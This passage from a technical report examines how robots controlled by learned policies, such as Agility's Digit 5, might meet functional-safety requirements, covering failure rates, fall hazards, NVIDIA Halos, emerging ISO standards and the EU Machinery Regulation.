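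Some faults, such as a power surge or a flooded cabinet, disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures do this, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost a hundred times the rate at which both channels fail independently. The pair reaches level d, and keeping the channels separate would help more than making each one slightly more reliable. The KNOWS filter has the same weakness because it relies on the policy's own attention.

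The failure rates of parts in series add up. If position sensing contributes 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the motor cut-off 10⁻⁷, the total is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is level d. If the function also needs a camera whose hardware fails at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the total rises to 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to level c. That total doesn't include the software's failures to recognise a person.

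### What a proof leaves out

The machine-checked proof for the skull-surgery robot assumes that the measured position is exact. If an encoder slips by one degree on a joint 60 cm from the tool, the tool is about 10 mm from where the software calculates it to be, so it can enter the forbidden region even though the theorem is correct.

A proof that a virtual barrier will hold also assumes that the processor runs the code on time, that the stored boundary doesn't change, and that the motor follows its commands. Hardware faults can break each of these assumptions, so designers add a second encoder, a timer that stops the robot if the code misses a deadline, a checksum on the stored boundary, and two separate ways to cut the motor's torque.

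Reliable hardware doesn't make up for a wrong rule. Two processors running the skull robot's original code would have produced matching outputs and still pushed the tool out of a sharp corner. Errors like this have no failure rate per hour, because the code fails every time the same situation arises. The standards therefore regulate how people specify, write, review and test safety software. A proof would be strong evidence for this part of the assessment.

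If a neural network overlooks a person, a duplicate network with the same weights will overlook the same person. If ten people an hour walk up to a robot and its detector misses one in a thousand of them, it misses 0.01 people per hour, which is ten thousand times the upper limit for performance level d. To meet that limit, the detector could miss no more than one approach in ten million.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

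The last resort for most industrial arms is a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors and lets mechanical brakes hold the joints. In a category 1 stop, the motors first bring the machine to a controlled halt and then lose power.

Digit needs power to stay upright. With its centre of mass about 1 m above the floor and its ankles limp, it would tip over like an upside-down pendulum:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

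A 2° lean grows to 23° in one second. Digit 5, the newest model, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about 1,000 J, two thousand times the kinetic energy of the example arm.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit whose safety controller was outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell, so the safety system itself created a hazard. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling. Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

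Agility designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without those barriers. The robot uses several sensors to detect people and can walk around them, stand still or sit down. It signals with lights and sounds before it moves. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts this graded response with a switch that shuts the robot down and requires someone to restart it.

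Sitting down is a sensible fallback because it removes much of the energy that a fall would release, and a seated robot can lose power without toppling from full height. However, people nearby are at risk until the robot is seated. If it takes 0.1 s to react and 1 s to sit, a person walking towards it covers 1.76 m in that time. If the robot falls instead, it can reach someone 1.8 m away. Allowing for both requires a gap of about 3.6 m, compared with 0.26 m for the example arm. Agility could justify a smaller gap by showing that such a fall is rare enough, but its safety argument would then depend partly on the reliability of the balance system.

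While the robot is sitting down, its legs, battery and balance software are all part of the safety function. The balance software may be learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the controller that coordinates Digit's body as a trained model. If that model also balances the robot as it sits, the stop depends on the model, and ordinary code can't simply cut the power when the model fails. A separate, hand-written sitting motion would help, as would joints that fold slowly when they lose power.

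There is little public evidence that Digit 5 does all this reliably. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner, but a video shows only that the response can work. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview from before the launch, Agility said "we have solved it" about safe operation near people, but in September 2026 Velagapudi was still describing a safety case under construction. Early access is due in the first half of 2027 and general sale by the end of that year.

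### What Halos is meant to add

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June, with Agility as its first user. Halos combines the IGX Thor computer, safety software and a laboratory that prepares customers for certification. Agility's Digit 5 uses the computer to detect people.

A detector needs a large processor, which is hard to certify because so much in it can fail. NVIDIA adds a small "safety island" to the same chip, with its own power, clock and connections. More than 22,000 built-in mechanisms check for hardware faults, and the island can respond if the main processor malfunctions. NVIDIA calls the island SIL 3 capable. SIL (safety integrity level) is the scale used in the broader standard IEC 61508, and SIL 3 covers the same failure rates as performance level e.

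A customer could use a "capable" part in a function of that grade, but this doesn't mean the customer's robot has reached the grade. The link that carries sensor data to the computer uses a SIL 2 protocol, equivalent to level d, and the sensors, the motors and Agility's own code all add their failure rates. The island can detect only the chip's miscalculations. If the network runs perfectly but classifies a crouching worker as a box, the island would not detect the error, because no hardware fault has occurred.

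NVIDIA argues that robot makers can build on its years of safety work for self-driving cars, and cites assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The argument is plausible for the chip and the operating system, which do much the same job in cars and robots. It is less convincing for detecting people, since a worker bending over a pallet next to the robot looks quite different from a pedestrian seen from a car. The work on cars also doesn't address balance, because a car stays upright when it stops.

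Halos may well make certification easier, but the supporting figures come from NVIDIA, which sells it. NVIDIA also runs the preparation laboratory, while other bodies, such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, issue the certificates. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory, which provides some outside check on its competence. The press coverage mostly relays the two companies' accounts, though Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal, adds that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. There seems to be no public, independent measurement of how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person.

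### The rules for balancing robots and learned safety functions

The existing standards don't fit a robot like Digit. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and leaves the integration of such robots into a workplace to a second part. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that publication is planned for around May 2028. Agility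 expects to put Digit 5 on general sale about five months before then, so the robot's first assessors will have to work from a draft, other standards and their own analysis of the risks.

The relevant document for learned components is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that is still unfinished. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of its third part, a set of examples, on 11 April 2026. An earlier ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a safety function without AI that guards AI-controlled equipment. A virtual barrier around a learned policy is the second case. According to the German standards body DIN, the new specification is meant to add requirements for both.

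Standards are voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is law. It replaces the current Machinery Directive from January 2027. Makers of most machines may declare conformity themselves, but an independent notified body must examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, as well as such systems built into a machine.

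The phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning after the sale. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the phrase also covers a network whose weights are frozen at the factory. This matters for Digit 5, which uses AI to detect people and which its maker expects to sell in the EU with a CE mark.

A learned policy that only controls the task, inside a conventional barrier, doesn't perform a safety function, so this rule doesn't apply to it. But the regulation also requires that autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A safety-rated space limit is the obvious way to meet the movement-space requirement. The task requirement is harder to meet, because a geometric limit can't be used to check whether the robot is doing the right task.

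### Which layers could pass today

The table applies these requirements to a fixed industrial arm controlled by a learned policy. Its verdicts are inferences, because no assessor appears to have published a ruling on most of these designs.

| Layer | Prospects today | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed space limit with a stop | Already in certified robots | Protection for anything that moves |
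| Spring wall or repulsive field | Poor as the only protection | A fixed bound on how far a pushing policy gets |
| Energy tank | Useful beside certified force and speed limits | Duplicate torque and position sensing, and a limit on steady force |
| Proved surgical boundary | Separate route, through medical device rules | The arm's mass and motor limits in the proof, and evidence for the hardware |
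| CBF with a fixed boundary | Good | Duplicate hardware, a guaranteed computing time, and a safe response when no command satisfies every constraint |
| CBF with a network that finds obstacles | Poor | Evidence of how often the network misses one |
| Verified braking | Good | Safety-rated sensing of people, measured stopping times, and evidence for the hardware |
| Learned safety filter | None as the function that protects people | An accepted way to assess a network's judgement of danger |

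Verified braking is the research design closest to factory practice because it resembles speed-and-separation monitoring. A factory would have to replace the motion-tracking system used in the experiments, possibly with safety-rated laser scanners. These don't need a neural network because they treat anything that enters a zone as a person. But they usually scan only a flat slice of the room, so the arm would have to stop earlier than it would if the system tracked the person's whole body.

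An engineer can run a CBF as ordinary, uncertified code and set a certified space limit a little beyond the CBF's boundary. When the CBF works, it slows the arm smoothly near the boundary, so the arm rarely reaches the certified limit and loses little time to emergency stops. If the CBF fails, the certified limit still stops the arm. A balancing robot can't use this arrangement until the stop itself can pass an assessment.
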